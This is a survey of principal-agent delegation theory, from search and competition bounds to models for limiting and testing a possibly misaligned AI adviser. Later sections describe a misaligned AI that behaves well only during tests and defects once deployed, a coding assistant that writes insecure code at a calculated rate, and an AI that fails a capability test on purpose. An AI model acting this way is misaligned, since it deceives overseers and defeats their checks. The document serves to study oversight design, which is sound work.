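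Choosing how to split the search costs works because the principal can set the agent's share of each cost equal to what the agent expects to gain from investigating that option. The agent then has no reason to search in a different order from the one the principal wants, or to search for too long. If the agent expects to gain more than the whole cost, the principal makes the agent pay all of it, so any excess searching costs the principal nothing. The principal cannot calculate these amounts without knowing how likely each of the agent's possible payoffs is.

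A principal who can choose how to split the cost of the search may do better by delegating than by searching alone. For example, if the manager has exactly the same goals as the firm, the chief executive can let the manager pay for the whole search.

### Options that arrive one at a time

Investments and job candidates often become unavailable if nobody acts quickly. Braun, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *Delegated online search*, study an agent who sees one option per round and must either propose it, which ends the search, or give it up for good. In one of their examples, which we can present as an investor with a financial adviser, there are two rounds:

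| Week | Investment | Chance | x (investor) | y (adviser's commission) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weak fund | 75% | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | Strong fund | 25% | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | Ordinary fund with a low commission | 75% | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | Ordinary fund with a high commission | 25% | 4 | 16 |

An investor choosing alone would take the strong fund if it appeared and otherwise wait for the second week, for an average of 5. But the adviser would rather wait than propose the strong fund, because a one in four chance of earning 16 is worth 4, while proposing the strong fund earns only 3. As long as the investor permits the high-commission fund, they never get the strong one and average at most 4.

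The investor does best to ban the weak fund and the high-commission fund. The adviser then proposes the strong fund when it appears, but has nothing to propose if the weak fund is followed by the high-commission one. The investor gets 4.25 on average.

If the adviser could see both weeks at once, the investor would need to ban only the weak fund. The adviser would give up the strong fund only when the high-commission fund was available, which happens in one case out of four, and the investor would get 4.75. An adviser who has to guess is harder to control, because he may reject a good investment now in the hope of a high commission later.

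With more rounds, the difference can be very large. Suppose there are ten rounds, and each option is worth 1 to the principal with probability 1/10 and otherwise nothing. The agent's payoff from each option is independent of the principal's and equally likely to be any of ten values, each 10,000 times the one below. If the agent sees all ten options together, the principal can accept any option worth 1. The agent proposes such an option whenever there is one, so the principal's expected payoff is the first-best, 0.65.

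Suppose options arrive one at a time and the agent finds one worth 1 to the principal. If the principal would still accept such an option on a higher rung in a later round, the agent waits for it. The chance that one appears there is 1 in 100, but it would be worth at least 10,000 times as much to the agent. The principal can prevent this waiting only by banning higher rungs in later rounds, which also rules out many good options.

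We can count what is left on a grid with a column for each round and a row for each rung. Permitting a square is useless if the principal also permits one that is both later and higher. The useful squares therefore form a descending staircase, which contains at most 19 of the 100 squares. Each square has a 1 in 100 chance of holding a good option, so the principal gets at most 0.19. With 100 rounds and a similar ladder of 100 rungs, the principal gets at most 0.02, compared with a first-best of 0.63. The preprint version of the paper, *Delegated Online Search* (2022), proves that lotteries do not change the order of magnitude.

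With n rounds, the principal can always secure 1/n of the first-best by accepting proposals only from the round with the highest average x. If the agent can see k rounds ahead or make up to k proposals, the guarantee improves to the order of k/n. If the agent can make as many proposals as there are rounds, the principal loses nothing by delegating, because she can demand to see every option and threaten to reject everything if the agent skips one.

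The ladder is also an extreme case, because with ten rungs the top one is worth 10³⁶ times the bottom one. Let α be the ratio of the agent's highest possible payoff to its lowest. If the principal can see the agent's payoffs, the loss is at most a factor on the order of log α/log log α, which grows slowly. If the principal knows only α, the loss can be a factor on the order of α. Seeing the agent's payoffs therefore helps the principal much more here than it did when the agent saw all the options together.

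### Competition between agents

A principal who cannot predict or check everything an agent does may still be able to choose among several agents. In *Delegating to Multiple Agents* (Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin, 2023), each agent proposes one option. The principal takes the best proposal, and the other agents get nothing.

The manager in the earlier example has a building, a packing line and a supplier deal to propose, worth 2, 7 and 10 to the firm. Acting alone, this manager proposes the building. If a second manager has a project worth 6, and each manager knows what the other has, the building would lose to that project, so the first manager proposes the packing line. If the second manager's project were worth 9, the first would have to propose the supplier deal. The chief executive doesn't need to set a threshold or know the odds.

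Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that when the agents know one another's options, the principal gets at least the value of the second-best agent's best option, much as the winner of an auction has to outbid the runner-up. Suppose managers hold equal shares of ten projects, and each project is equally likely to be worth anything between 0 and 1 to the firm. With two managers, the firm gets at least 0.76 on average, and with five, at least 0.81. A single opposed manager who held all ten projects and could choose freely gave the firm 0.09.

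This protection fails if one agent is much better than the rest. If one manager's worst project beats everything the others have, that manager can ignore them, and the chief executive is in effect dealing with a single agent.

It can also fail if the principal settles ties at random. Suppose two managers each have a building worth 2 to the firm and 9 to themselves, and a supplier deal worth 10 to the firm and 1 to themselves. If the chief executive tosses a coin between equal proposals and both managers propose their buildings, each expects 4.5 and would get only 1 by switching to the supplier deal. If the chief executive instead announces that the first manager wins all ties, the second manager cannot win with a building and so has a reason to offer the supplier deal. The first manager then has to match it, and the firm gets 10 instead of 2.

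Competition is also much weaker when agents can't see what their rivals have. Bidders in a sealed auction often bid less than an item is worth to them, accepting a lower chance of winning for a larger gain if they win. Similarly, managers may propose projects that are bad for the firm, hoping their rivals have nothing better. If the managers' payoffs fall steeply enough as x rises, there is an equilibrium in which every manager proposes the project that is worst for the firm. With two managers and five projects each, the firm then gets 0.24 instead of at least 0.76. Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that no rule designed without knowledge of the odds can exclude such outcomes.

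A principal who does know the odds can rely less on competition between agents. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Delegated Search*, Bechtel and Dughmi (2025) show that when k agents all have the same kinds of options, a simple threshold guarantees the principal the first-best minus a fraction of order at most (ln k)/k. No deterministic rule can reduce this loss below order 1/k. If the agents differ, the guarantee can be as low as half the first-best, because one agent may have all the useful options.

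Their guarantees hold even if the agents don't compete and each tries to minimize the principal's payoff while keeping some chance of winning. The researchers conclude that the gain from adding agents comes largely from the bigger pool of acceptable options.

The case that limited a single manager to half of the first-best shows how this can work. Each of ten projects had a 1/1,000 chance of being a breakthrough, worth 100 to the firm, and was otherwise an ordinary project worth 1. The manager preferred the ordinary ones. Suppose instead that five such managers have two projects each, and the chief executive lets one manager propose anything but accepts only breakthroughs from the other four. The firm then almost always has an ordinary project to fall back on, and can still get a breakthrough from any of the four. Its average payoff is 1.79, or 90% of the first-best, compared with about 1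 when a single manager has all ten projects. The four managers propose breakthroughs because the chief executive will accept nothing else from them, not because they are trying to outdo each other.

### Choosing several items at once

Sometimes the agent proposes a set of items, such as a group of projects that fits a budget. The principal's payoff is then usually the sum of the items' values, and the results depend on which combinations are possible.

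A constraint is downward-closed if removing items from an allowed set always leaves an allowed set. Budgets have this property, because a firm that can afford three projects can afford any two of them. A matroid is a downward-closed constraint under which any allowed set can also be extended with some item from any larger allowed set. "At most five projects" and "at most one project from each department" are both matroids. An agent that keeps adding items until no more are allowed will always end up with the largest possible number, whichever items it picks.

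Many constraints are not matroids. Suppose a firm has 1,000 sites with ten possible improvements at each, but can work at only one site. If it has a plan with one improvement at the first site, it cannot add either improvement from a plan with two at the second.

This example also shows why delegating can be easier than gambling. Suppose each improvement is worth 1 with probability 1/10 and otherwise nothing. The improvements at the best site are worth about 4.9 in total on average. A gambler who sees the improvements one by one, site by site, must commit to a site when accepting the first improvement. The gambler can expect at most 0.9 more from the site's unseen improvements, so the total is at most 1.9 on average. A manager sees every improvement before proposing a plan. If the chief executive accepts only plans worth at least 4, the manager almost always has one to propose, and the firm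 then gets at least 4.

With more sites and more improvements at each, the gambler's share can shrink towards zero. Hajiaghayi and Shin credit Rubinstein (2016) with showing that no fixed guarantee for gamblers holds across all downward-closed constraints. In 2025, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi, Krysta and Shin found that delegation does guarantee a fixed share across them, about 11% of the first-best. They also proved that delegation and prophet inequalities correspond exactly only for matroids. Under other constraints, a gambler's guarantee may still carry over to a principal, but a principal can sometimes do well where no gambler could.

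### The bounds of November 2026

Two papers from November 2026 improve these guarantees. In the first, Abdi and colleagues prove that a principal can secure half of the first-best under any matroid constraint, up from a quarter. No higher guarantee is possible, because half is already the limit for a single item.

A threshold for each item is not always enough. In an example from the paper, the agent can choose any two of three items:

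| Item | x (principal) | y (agent) |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 12 with probability 1/4, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| First safe item | 1 | 2 |
| Second safe item | 1 | 2 |

If the principal permits every pair, the agent always chooses the two safe items, and the principal gets 2. If the principal permits at most one safe item, the agent adds the risky item whenever it is worth 12, because the agent values any extra item. The principal's average payoff rises to 4, compared with a first-best of 4.75.

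The general rule reserves places in the same way. It divides the items into blocks, starting with the highest expected value per place, and gives each block a number of places and a threshold. The rule sets the threshold so that the total expected excess of the block's items over it equals the threshold times the number of places. For the risky item, (12 − θ)/4 = θ, so θ is 2.4. As in the proof for one item, the first-best is at most the sum of the thresholds for all the places plus the total expected excess. These two amounts are now equal, and Abdi and colleagues show that even the agent's worst possible proposal is worth at least one of them on average. The matroid property matters here because it lets an agent who has left a place empty fill it whenever a suitable item is available.

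The second paper, dated a day later, covers all downward-closed constraints. Abdi and colleagues give a short proof that a single threshold on a proposal's total value secures 30% of the first-best. They raise the guarantee to 29/70, or about 41%, using a larger family of rules. If every rule in the family fell short, the values would have to satisfy inequalities that contradict one another, and they check this contradiction by computer in exact arithmetic. The principal needs to know only the constraint and the odds for x, though finding the right rule may take a long time.

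They also show that a guarantee of one half is impossible for these constraints. Suppose a manager has a budget of 3 and can choose from five items:

| Item | Cost | x (firm) | y (manager) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 one time in three, or else nothing | 3 |
| B | 2 | 9 one time in three, or else nothing | 2 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| E | 3 | 900 one time in a hundred, or else nothing | 0.01 |

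The first-best is 20.22. If the chief executive permits D, the manager always proposes it, and the firm gets 10. If the chief executive bans D but permits A and C together when A is worth 9, the firm gets 12 a third of the time. Otherwise it can rely only on E, which is worth 9 on average, so the average is again 10. A stricter chief executive could accept only E, or A and B together when both are worth 9. The firm then gets 18 one time in nine and 9 on average otherwise, which also averages 10.

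No rule without a lottery does better, so the firm's share is at most 49.5%. Accepting some proposals by lottery could raise its payoff to at most 10.022. Abdi and colleagues use a larger family of examples to lower the limit to 48.1%, even for a principal who uses lotteries and knows the agent's payoffs. The best possible guarantee for downward-closed constraints therefore lies between 41.4% and 48.1%.

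## Limiting an AI adviser whose goals are unknown

Many of the guarantees so far protect a principal against an agent with almost any goals, as long as the principal can check what a proposal is worth. Someone who takes advice from an AI system often can't check. A doctor who asks an AI which patients need an operation gets only a prediction, and may not learn whether it was right until long after operating.

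The doctor may also be unsure whether the AI shares the doctor's goals at all. In Holmström's budget problem, the manager always wants too much, but still asks for more when the firm needs more. A fully misaligned adviser would ask for less when the firm needs more, so a principal who follows its advice can end up worse off than with no adviser. Economists have recently begun to model this by giving the AI some probability of being aligned and assuming the worst if it is not.

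### Choosing what the AI can see

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a principal whose only safeguard is to limit what the AI sees. Suppose a hospital offers a risky treatment. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. The hospital knows from past data that 40% of patients need the treatment, but not which ones. It shows the AI one more attribute of each patient, and the AI reports how many patients with and without that attribute need treatment. The hospital then treats each group in which at least half the patients need treatment according to the report.

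The hospital knows that the attribute's prevalence is 40%, so it can check that the AI's figures average out to that. Both an aligned and a misaligned AI know the truth, but the aligned one reports it, while the misaligned one gives the most harmful report that passes this check.

Suppose 40% of patients have the attribute. In the best case, these are exactly the patients who need treatment, and an aligned AI tells the hospital so. The payoff is then 0.4 per patient. In the worst case, the attribute is just as informative, but a misaligned AI lies about it:

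| Group | Share of all patients | Truly need treatment | Need treatment according to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the attribute | 40% | All | None |
| Without the attribute | 60% | None | Two thirds |

Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report fits the hospital's data. The hospital treats the larger group, in which nobody needs treatment, and gets a payoff of −0.6. Without the AI, it would treat nobody and get 0.

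Now suppose the attribute marks only 10% of patients. A misaligned AI can still persuade the hospital to treat those patients even if none of them needs it, but it can't get the other 90% treated. It would have to claim that at least half of them need treatment, which is 45% of all patients, and the hospital knows only 40% do. The worst payoff is therefore −0.1. The best is 0.1, because an aligned AI can also influence the treatment of only 10% of patients.

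This protection disappears once 20% of patients have the attribute. Half of the remaining 80% is exactly 40%, so a misaligned AI can get the hospital to treat the larger group.

| Share of patients the attribute marks | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| 40% | 0.4 | −0.6 |

Fudenberg and Liang look for the efficient frontier, the pairs of best and worst cases where the hospital can't improve one without worsening the other. Up to 20%, each gain in the best case lowers the worst case by the same amount. Beyond that, each gain lowers the worst case by twice as much. The 30% attribute isn't on the frontier, because the hospital could toss a coin to choose between the attributes in the rows above and below it. The best case would still average 0.3, but the worst would average −0.4 instead of −0.5.

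If the hospital weights the two cases by the probability that the AI is misaligned, it should use the 40% attribute when this probability is below one third. Between one third and one half, it should use an attribute that marks just under 20% of patients. Above one half, it should ignore the AI. If fewer than a third of patients need treatment, the AI can never get the larger group treated, so the hospital has no reason to compromise. It should then use the AI fully when the probability is below one half and ignore it when the probability is above one half.

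A hospital with data on several kinds of patient should limit the AI in one group at a time as misalignment becomes more likely. Suppose 65% of one group and 52% of another need treatment, and the hospital would treat everyone in both groups without the AI. It should start limiting the AI in the first group once the probability of misalignment passes 12.5%, by using an attribute that lets the AI leave at most 30% of those patients untreated. In the second group, which is more evenly divided, past data are a poor guide and the AI's help is more valuable, so the hospital should wait until the probability reaches about 48%.

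These figures compare extremes. The best case requires an attribute that sorts patients perfectly, and few real attributes do. The worst case assumes that the hospital takes the report at face value, as the best case does. If the hospital could instead commit to never treating the 60% without the attribute, the worst case would improve from −0.6 to −0.4, and the best case would stay the same. But a hospital that believed the report would want to break this rule.

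Fudenberg and Liang also consider a hospital that knows something about how informative an attribute can be. For example, some patterns of irregular heartbeat might prove that a patient needs an operation, while no pattern could prove that a patient doesn't need one. Suppose 30% of patients need treatment, and the hospital picks an attribute that marks 8% of patients. It knows that at least 24% of the patients with the attribute need treatment, as do at least 24% of those without it. A misaligned AI then can't direct treatment at a group in which nobody needs it. The best case is 0.083 and the worst is −0.044, so the AI is worth consulting even if there is a 60% chance that it is misaligned. With attributes of this kind, the AI remains useful until that chance reaches about 71%.

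### Limiting how far advice can move a decision

The hospital can't limit the AI just by withholding attributes if the AI has information of its own, such as its reading of an X-ray. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) ask how far a principal should let such an AI's advice change a decision. Their AI reports how likely it thinks each state of the world is. With a known probability, the AI is aligned and reports its true belief. Otherwise it may report anything. The principal looks for the decision rule with the best guaranteed payoff. Dworczak and Smolin want a rule that is safe whatever a misaligned AI does, although they don't expect it to be hostile.

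Every optimal rule is provably equivalent to choosing a trust region, a set of reports that the principal takes at face value. If the AI reports a belief outside this region, the principal acts as if it had reported the closest belief inside. The closest belief is the one that would give the principal the smallest loss, if acted on, were the AI's actual report true. When there are only two states, the region is an interval, and the principal treats any report outside it as the nearer endpoint, much as a cap limits a biased manager's budget.

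In their main example, a doctor decides whether to order more tests for a patient. The doctor wants to test sick patients and not healthy ones, and both mistakes are equally bad. The doctor and the AI have independent evidence, and the probability of illness suggested by each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If α is the probability that the AI is aligned, and α is above one half, the lower end of the trust region is

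[√((1 − α)(1 + 2α)) − (1 − α)] / 2α,

and the upper end is 1 minus this.

| Probability that the AI is aligned | Reports the doctor takes at face value | Guaranteed share of correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | None | 75.0% |
| 60% | 0.45 to 0.55 | 75.3% |
| 75% | 0.36 to 0.64 | 76.7% |
| 90% | 0.24 to 0.76 | 79.7% |
| 99% | 0.08 to 0.92 | 82.8% |
| 100% | All | 83.3% |

The doctor working alone is right 75% of the time. If there is a 75% chance that the AI is aligned, a doctor who takes all its reports at face value could be right as little as 69% of the time.

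To see where the figure of 0.36 comes from, suppose the AI reports a probability below 0.36. An aligned AI does this 36% of the time, when its average belief is 0.18. A misaligned AI does the most harm by sending a low report whenever it thinks the patient is probably sick. This happens half of the time, when its average belief is 0.75. The doctor should weight these cases by 0.75 × 0.36 = 0.27 and 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The average belief behind a low report is then

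(0.27 × 0.18 + 0.125 × 0.75) / (0.27 + 0.125) ≈ 0.36.

Now suppose the AI reports a 99% chance of illness when the doctor's own evidence suggests 30%. If the doctor took the report at face value, the combined probability would be 98%. Instead, the doctor treats the report as 64%, which gives a combined probability of 43%, and orders no tests. With this trust region, the AI can change the decision only when the doctor's own estimate is between 36% and 64%.

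Unlike a principal with a threshold for proposals, the doctor doesn't need to commit to this rule. A doctor who fears the most harmful strategy believes that a low report means 0.36, and so wants to act on that belief. Dworczak and Smolin prove this whenever the possible beliefs and the principal's own evidence take finitely many values, and separately for cases like this one.

When there are only two states, an AI with at most a 50% probability of being aligned is useless, because a misaligned AI can lie often enough to make the reports uninformative. Lying is less effective when there are more states. Suppose a patient has one of four equally likely diseases, and the AI knows which. If the AI is aligned with a probability of 40%, it names the right disease at least that often. A misaligned AI trying to make its reports as uninformative as possible names the three wrong diseases equally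 often, so each is named 20% of the time overall. The disease named is still twice as likely as any other. The reports become worthless only if the probability of alignment falls to 25%. With N states, this threshold lies between 1/N and one half, depending on what the AI knows.

The principal must also be able to respond flexibly. If there are only two possible actions and the principal has no other evidence, Dworczak and Smolin find that it is nearly always best either to trust every report or to ignore them all. Suppose the AI at the hospital where 40% of patients need treatment knows exactly which ones do. Following it yields a payoff of 0.4 if it is aligned and −0.6 if it is not, so the hospital should follow it only if the probability of alignment is above 60%. Fudenberg and Liang's hospital could use the AI at probabilities down to 50%, because it could show the AI less information.

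### Deciding which decisions to delegate

A principal may also have to choose which kinds of decision to give an AI. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) begins with the most demanding case, in which the principal is willing to let the AI make any decision.

If the AI shares the principal's goals, a theorem that Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 gives the exact condition. The principal must totally trust the AI's beliefs, which means that

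E[X | the AI expects X to be at least t] ≥ t

for every quantity X and every number t. For example, if the principal learns that the AI expects a project to earn at least $1 million, the principal must then expect at least $1 million too.

Herrmann and colleagues extend this to an AI that may have different goals. If the principal would prefer option a to option b after learning exactly what the AI believes and wants, the AI must also prefer a to b. This must hold for every pair of options and every combination of beliefs and goals the AI might have. Whenever the AI considers one event more likely than another, the principal must also consider it at least as likely as the other.

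The condition is so strict because a single disagreement is enough to make delegating some decision a mistake. Suppose that, with certain beliefs and goals, the AI would choose b where the principal would choose a. The principal then loses by delegating a decision in which the choice between a and b matters only if the AI has those beliefs and goals. The theorem assumes that the AI might face such specially constructed decisions, but a principal who delegates only one kind of decision can rule most of them out.

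For example, suppose the AI's only decision is whether to buy a bet that pays 1 if it rains. The principal thinks the chance of rain is 50%. The AI will put it at either 60% or 40%, and the principal is sure that it will rain if the AI's estimate is 60% and stay dry if it is 40%. If the bet costs 0.9, the AI turns it down even when its estimate is 60%, although the principal would then want to buy it. The principal should still delegate, because they would also turn down this bet without the AI's information, and the AI never does worse than the principal would alone, whatever the price.

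An AI can also be worth using because it has more options. In another example, a principal acting alone faces one of the first three gambles below, chosen at random, while an AI with the same goals and beliefs faces one drawn from all five. Either can decline the gamble and get 0.

| Gamble | Equally likely payoffs | Average | Available to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Both |
| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Both |
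| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | Both |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | AI only |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | AI only |

Both decline the third gamble. The principal therefore averages (2 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.67 by choosing alone and (2 + 0 + 0 + 2.5 + 5)/5 = 1.9 by delegating. If the AI wanted a share of the proceeds, the principal should still delegate as long as the AI took less than 1.23, the difference between these averages. Herrmann and colleagues point out that extra options can also make things much worse if some of them are bad for the principal.

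Greater accuracy can also make up for different goals, though one of the paper's examples overstates the effect. A box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225 with equal probability. Its average value is −$12.50, so a principal without further information leaves it closed. An expert can rule out one of the wrong amounts before deciding, but cares less than the principal about differences between large sums. The paper concludes that the principal should pay this expert $50. But the outcomes listed in its appendix average only about $23 before the fee, so delegating is worthwhile only if the fee is lower than that.

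### Setting caps according to what the AI can do

So far the principal has had to rely on prior beliefs about the AI. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) let the principal ask the AI about itself first. Only the AI knows its goals, which actions it can take and how much information it has. The principal commits to a rule that sets the AI's rewards or permitted actions based on what the AI reports.

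One assumption is that an AI can hide its ability to solve a hard problem by leaving the problem unsolved, but can't fake an ability it lacks. The AI also acts after making its report, so the rule has to make it both honest and obedient. The rule must deter misreporting and disobedience in combination as well as separately, because an AI might gain by misreporting its type and then disobeying the instructions meant for that type.

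In the paper's first application, the principal has the chief executive's payoffs from the budget problem and the AI has the manager's. The principal evaluates the AI, then chooses which actions to permit. In this setting, the value of the evaluation depends on whether more capable systems are more biased or less biased.

Suppose an AI sets the budget in the earlier example and is equally likely to have a bias of 0.1 or 0.4. The best caps for these biases are 0.9 and 0.6. Suppose also that only one of the two types has the skill to pass a certain test.

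If only the less biased type has the skill to pass the test, the principal can set a cap of 0.9 for an AI that passes and 0.6 for one that fails. Both types prefer the higher cap, so the skilled type passes, but the other can't. The expected loss is 0.042, the same as if the principal could observe the bias directly.

If the more biased type has the skill, the principal would like to give the lower cap to an AI that passes. But the skilled AI would then fail deliberately, so the principal would learn nothing from the test. The principal's best option is a single cap of 0.71, with an expected loss of 0.047. Bergemann and colleagues prove versions of both results for the case where a single scale describes both capability and bias. When bias rises with capability on one part of the scale and falls on another, the best rule combines the two approaches.

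In their second application, an AI can take any action, but its bias is uncertain. The principal can lower the average bias or reduce the uncertainty about it, which they call improving interpretability. Either change lets the principal set a looser rule. In the budget example, a principal who thinks the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4 sets the same cap as one who knows it is 0.29.

The two improvements have similar effects on the rule, but Bergemann and colleagues find that each is worth more when the other is already in place. If the old training method gave the AI a bias of 0 or 0.2 with equal probability and a new one gives it a bias of exactly 0.1, the expected loss falls by 0.0068. If the new method gives a bias of exactly 0.3 instead of 0.2 or 0.4, the loss falls by only 0.0009, because the cap is already tight and the AI has little freedom to misuse.

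Rewards could achieve much more than caps. The principals in earlier sections usually couldn't pay their agents for good choices, but a developer can raise an AI's reward without spending money. In one example, a weaker AI chooses how to reward a stronger one, and can observe the stronger AI's bias but not the state. Bergemann and colleagues show how to limit the weaker AI's choice of reward schedules so that the stronger AI always takes the human's preferred action, even if both AIs are biased and the human doesn't know by how much. This requires the stronger AI to value the reward exactly as it does in the model, which is a strong assumption about a system whose goals are unknown.

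### What the principal can verify

The safeguards differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about what the principal can verify:

| Model | What the principal can check | What the principal can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Liang | Whether the report fits known averages | How an attribute is related to the need for treatment |
| Dworczak and Smolin | Almost nothing about a single report | Whether the AI believes what it reports |
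| Herrmann and colleagues | Nothing before delegating | The AI's goals, accuracy and options |
| Bergemann and colleagues | Any capability that the AI demonstrates | The AI's goals and any capability that it hides |

In Fudenberg and Liang's model, the hospital has to share information with the AI because the AI can't distinguish between patients without it. In Dworczak and Smolin's model, the doctor should not share private evidence with the AI. The doctor can combine that evidence with the AI's report without the AI's help, and a misaligned AI could use it to choose a more harmful report.

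*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) distinguishes verification, which limits what an AI can credibly claim about itself, from monitoring, which produces evidence about how it behaves. Tian also distinguishes what an AI can do from what the principal authorises it to do. The principal can cap the AI's actions just by limiting what it is authorised to do, so a cap can work even if the principal never verifies the AI's goals. To choose the right cap, however, the principal needs some idea of how biased the AI might be.

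The trust region depends just as heavily on the probability of alignment, which Dworczak and Smolin take as given. Suppose the doctor believes there is a 90% chance that the AI is aligned and trusts reports between 0.24 and 0.76, but the true probability is 60%. The guaranteed share of correct decisions falls to about 71%, below the 75% the doctor could achieve without the AI. Testing the AI before relying on it is one way to improve the estimate.

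## Testing an AI system before relying on it

A test can improve a principal's estimate of whether an AI is aligned only if aligned and misaligned systems sometimes behave differently in it. A misaligned system that recognises the test, and cares only about what it can do once deployed, does best to behave well until then. Both kinds of system then pass, so a principal who put the chance of alignment at 60% should still put it at 60% after a thousand perfect results. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares this behaviour to that of Volkswagen diesel cars whose software lowered emissions only during tests. A test can still prove that a system has a particular ability, even if the system recognises the test.

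In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) ask what a principal can gain by hiding from the system whether a task is real or a test. The principal cannot restrict the system's actions or punish it, and can only decide how many tests to run and whether to deploy it afterwards.

### A game with hidden tests

The system faces the same choice in every test and in the real task: it can behave well, as the principal wants, or badly. Only the real task affects anyone's payoff:

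| Outcome | x (principal) | y (aligned system) | y (misaligned system) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed, behaves well | G | G | −1 |
| Deployed, behaves badly | −1 | −1 | R |
| Not deployed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

G and R are both positive. G is the principal's gain from good behaviour relative to the harm from bad behaviour, and R is what a misaligned system gains from behaving badly relative to what it loses by behaving well. The −1 in the last column means a misaligned system would rather stay undeployed than behave well in the real task. Chen and colleagues chose this assumption as a worst case.

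If the tests look exactly like the real task and the system does not remember earlier rounds, it can't tell which round it is in. It therefore can't plan to behave well in the tests and badly afterwards, and must behave well with the same probability p in every round. A principal could keep the system from remembering earlier rounds by running identical copies of it or by resetting it after each round.

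Suppose the principal deploys the system only if it passes all N tests. An aligned system always behaves well. A misaligned one passes with probability pᴺ, and its average payoff from the real task is (1 − p)R − p. Overall it can expect

pᴺ[R − (R + 1)p].

If p is 0, the system never gets through the tests, and if p is 1, it always gets through and then loses 1. The derivative is

NRpᴺ⁻¹ − (N + 1)(R + 1)pᴺ,

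which is zero at

p = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1).

The second factor, R/(R + 1), is the value of p at which a misaligned system gains nothing from deployment. The system always chooses a lower p, but gets closer to this value as the number of tests grows.

| Number of tests | p if R = 1 | Chance of deployment if R = 1 | p if R = 4 | Chance of deployment if R = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
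| 3 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.0004 | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| 30 | 0.48 | Almost 0 | 0.77 | 0.0005 |

When the principal adds tests, a misaligned system behaves better in each one but has to pass more of them. Chen and colleagues prove that the second effect is always stronger, so the system's chance of being deployed falls with each added test. A system with more to gain from behaving badly tries harder to pass. When R is 4, the principal needs thirty tests to achieve about what ten achieve when R is 1.

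In 1997, the economists Piccione and Rubinstein described a puzzle in which a forgetful agent may want to abandon a plan partway through, even though the plan looked best at the start and the agent has learned nothing new. Chen and colleagues assume that the system reasons in one of the ways that avoid this inconsistency.

### Screening out or disciplining

Only misaligned systems ever fail hidden tests, so the tests screen some of them out. The tests also improve the behavior of the misaligned systems that pass, which behave well in the real task with probability p but would always behave badly without tests.

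Disciplining is the better aim if some value of p would make deployment worthwhile for both sides. The principal gains from deploying a system it knows to be misaligned only if p is above 1/(G + 1), and the system gains only if p is below R/(R + 1). A value of p can meet both conditions only if R is greater than 1/G. If no value does, the principal should demand a perfect record over as many tests as possible. Its average payoff then approaches (1 − π)G, where π is the probability that the system is misaligned, which is what it would get if it could see which systems were aligned.

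Suppose G and R are both 4, and the system is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. Any p between 0.2 and 0.8 suits both sides. Perfect screening would give the principal 0.5 × 4 = 2 on average. The principal could instead run very many tests and deploy any system that behaves well in at least 75% of them. A misaligned system would behave well just over 75% of the time and almost always pass. Deploying it would then be worth about 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 = 2.75 to the principal, which brings the average across both types of system to about 3.4. Moving the pass mark towards 80% raises this average towards 3.5, but above 80% a misaligned system would rather fail.

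If G is 4, one good result makes up for four bad ones. That value is too high for many uses of AI. If a single bad act could be disastrous, G is close to zero, and the principal should try to screen out every misaligned system.

Screening works less well on a milder kind of misalignment. Kovařík and colleagues imagine a company that tests a coding assistant on 1,000 tasks and then uses it 10,000 times. A misaligned assistant gains 1 whenever it writes insecure code in real use, but loses nothing by writing secure code. Its best plan is to write insecure code on about one task in 1,000, which gives it a 37% chance of passing every test. If the company initially put the chance of misalignment at 50%, a perfect record should lower that estimate only to 27%. Testing still limits how often the assistant misbehaves, since it writes insecure code only about 10 times in 10,000 uses. If it instead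 misbehaved at a fixed rate of 1%, regardless of the consequences, a perfect record would lower the estimate to below 1 in 20,000.

Chen and colleagues show that if a misaligned system prefers behaving well to staying undeployed, the principal can make it behave well almost all the time, even without committing to a strategy in advance.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Screening works even if the principal cannot commit in advance to how it will act on the results. The principal will want to refuse the system after a failure, because it then knows the system is misaligned, and will want to deploy the system after enough perfect results.

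Disciplining requires the principal to commit to the pass mark. In the example with G and R at 4, a misaligned system that behaves well 75% of the time is worth deploying, so without commitment the principal would deploy it even if it failed. A system that foresees this has no reason to behave well. In equilibrium, a misaligned system behaves well 20% of the time, which leaves the principal indifferent about deploying it. The principal's average payoff falls from nearly 3.5 to 2, which is also the payoff under perfect screening. A single test is enough for this outcome if the principal also deploys two in seven of the systems that fail.

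If the system remembers earlier rounds, the principal can hide when the tests will end by choosing the number of tests at random. Suppose the number is equally likely to be anything from zero to nine, and the principal deploys the system if it passes every test. Deployment is then equally likely to come in any of the ten rounds, so a misaligned system gains nothing by waiting. It behaves badly in the first round, and the principal catches it nine times out of ten.

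The rest of the time, the principal has to deploy a system without testing it. A principal who thinks misalignment is likely would rather break this plan, and Chen and colleagues prove that the tests are then useless unless the principal can commit to it. In the last round that could be real, a misaligned system knows that no tests remain and behaves badly, so the principal refuses to deploy. That makes the previous round the last one that could be real, and the same reasoning rules out deployment there and in every earlier round. With G and R at 1 and a 60% chance of misalignment, the principal gets 0, compared with nearly 0.4 if the system forgets.

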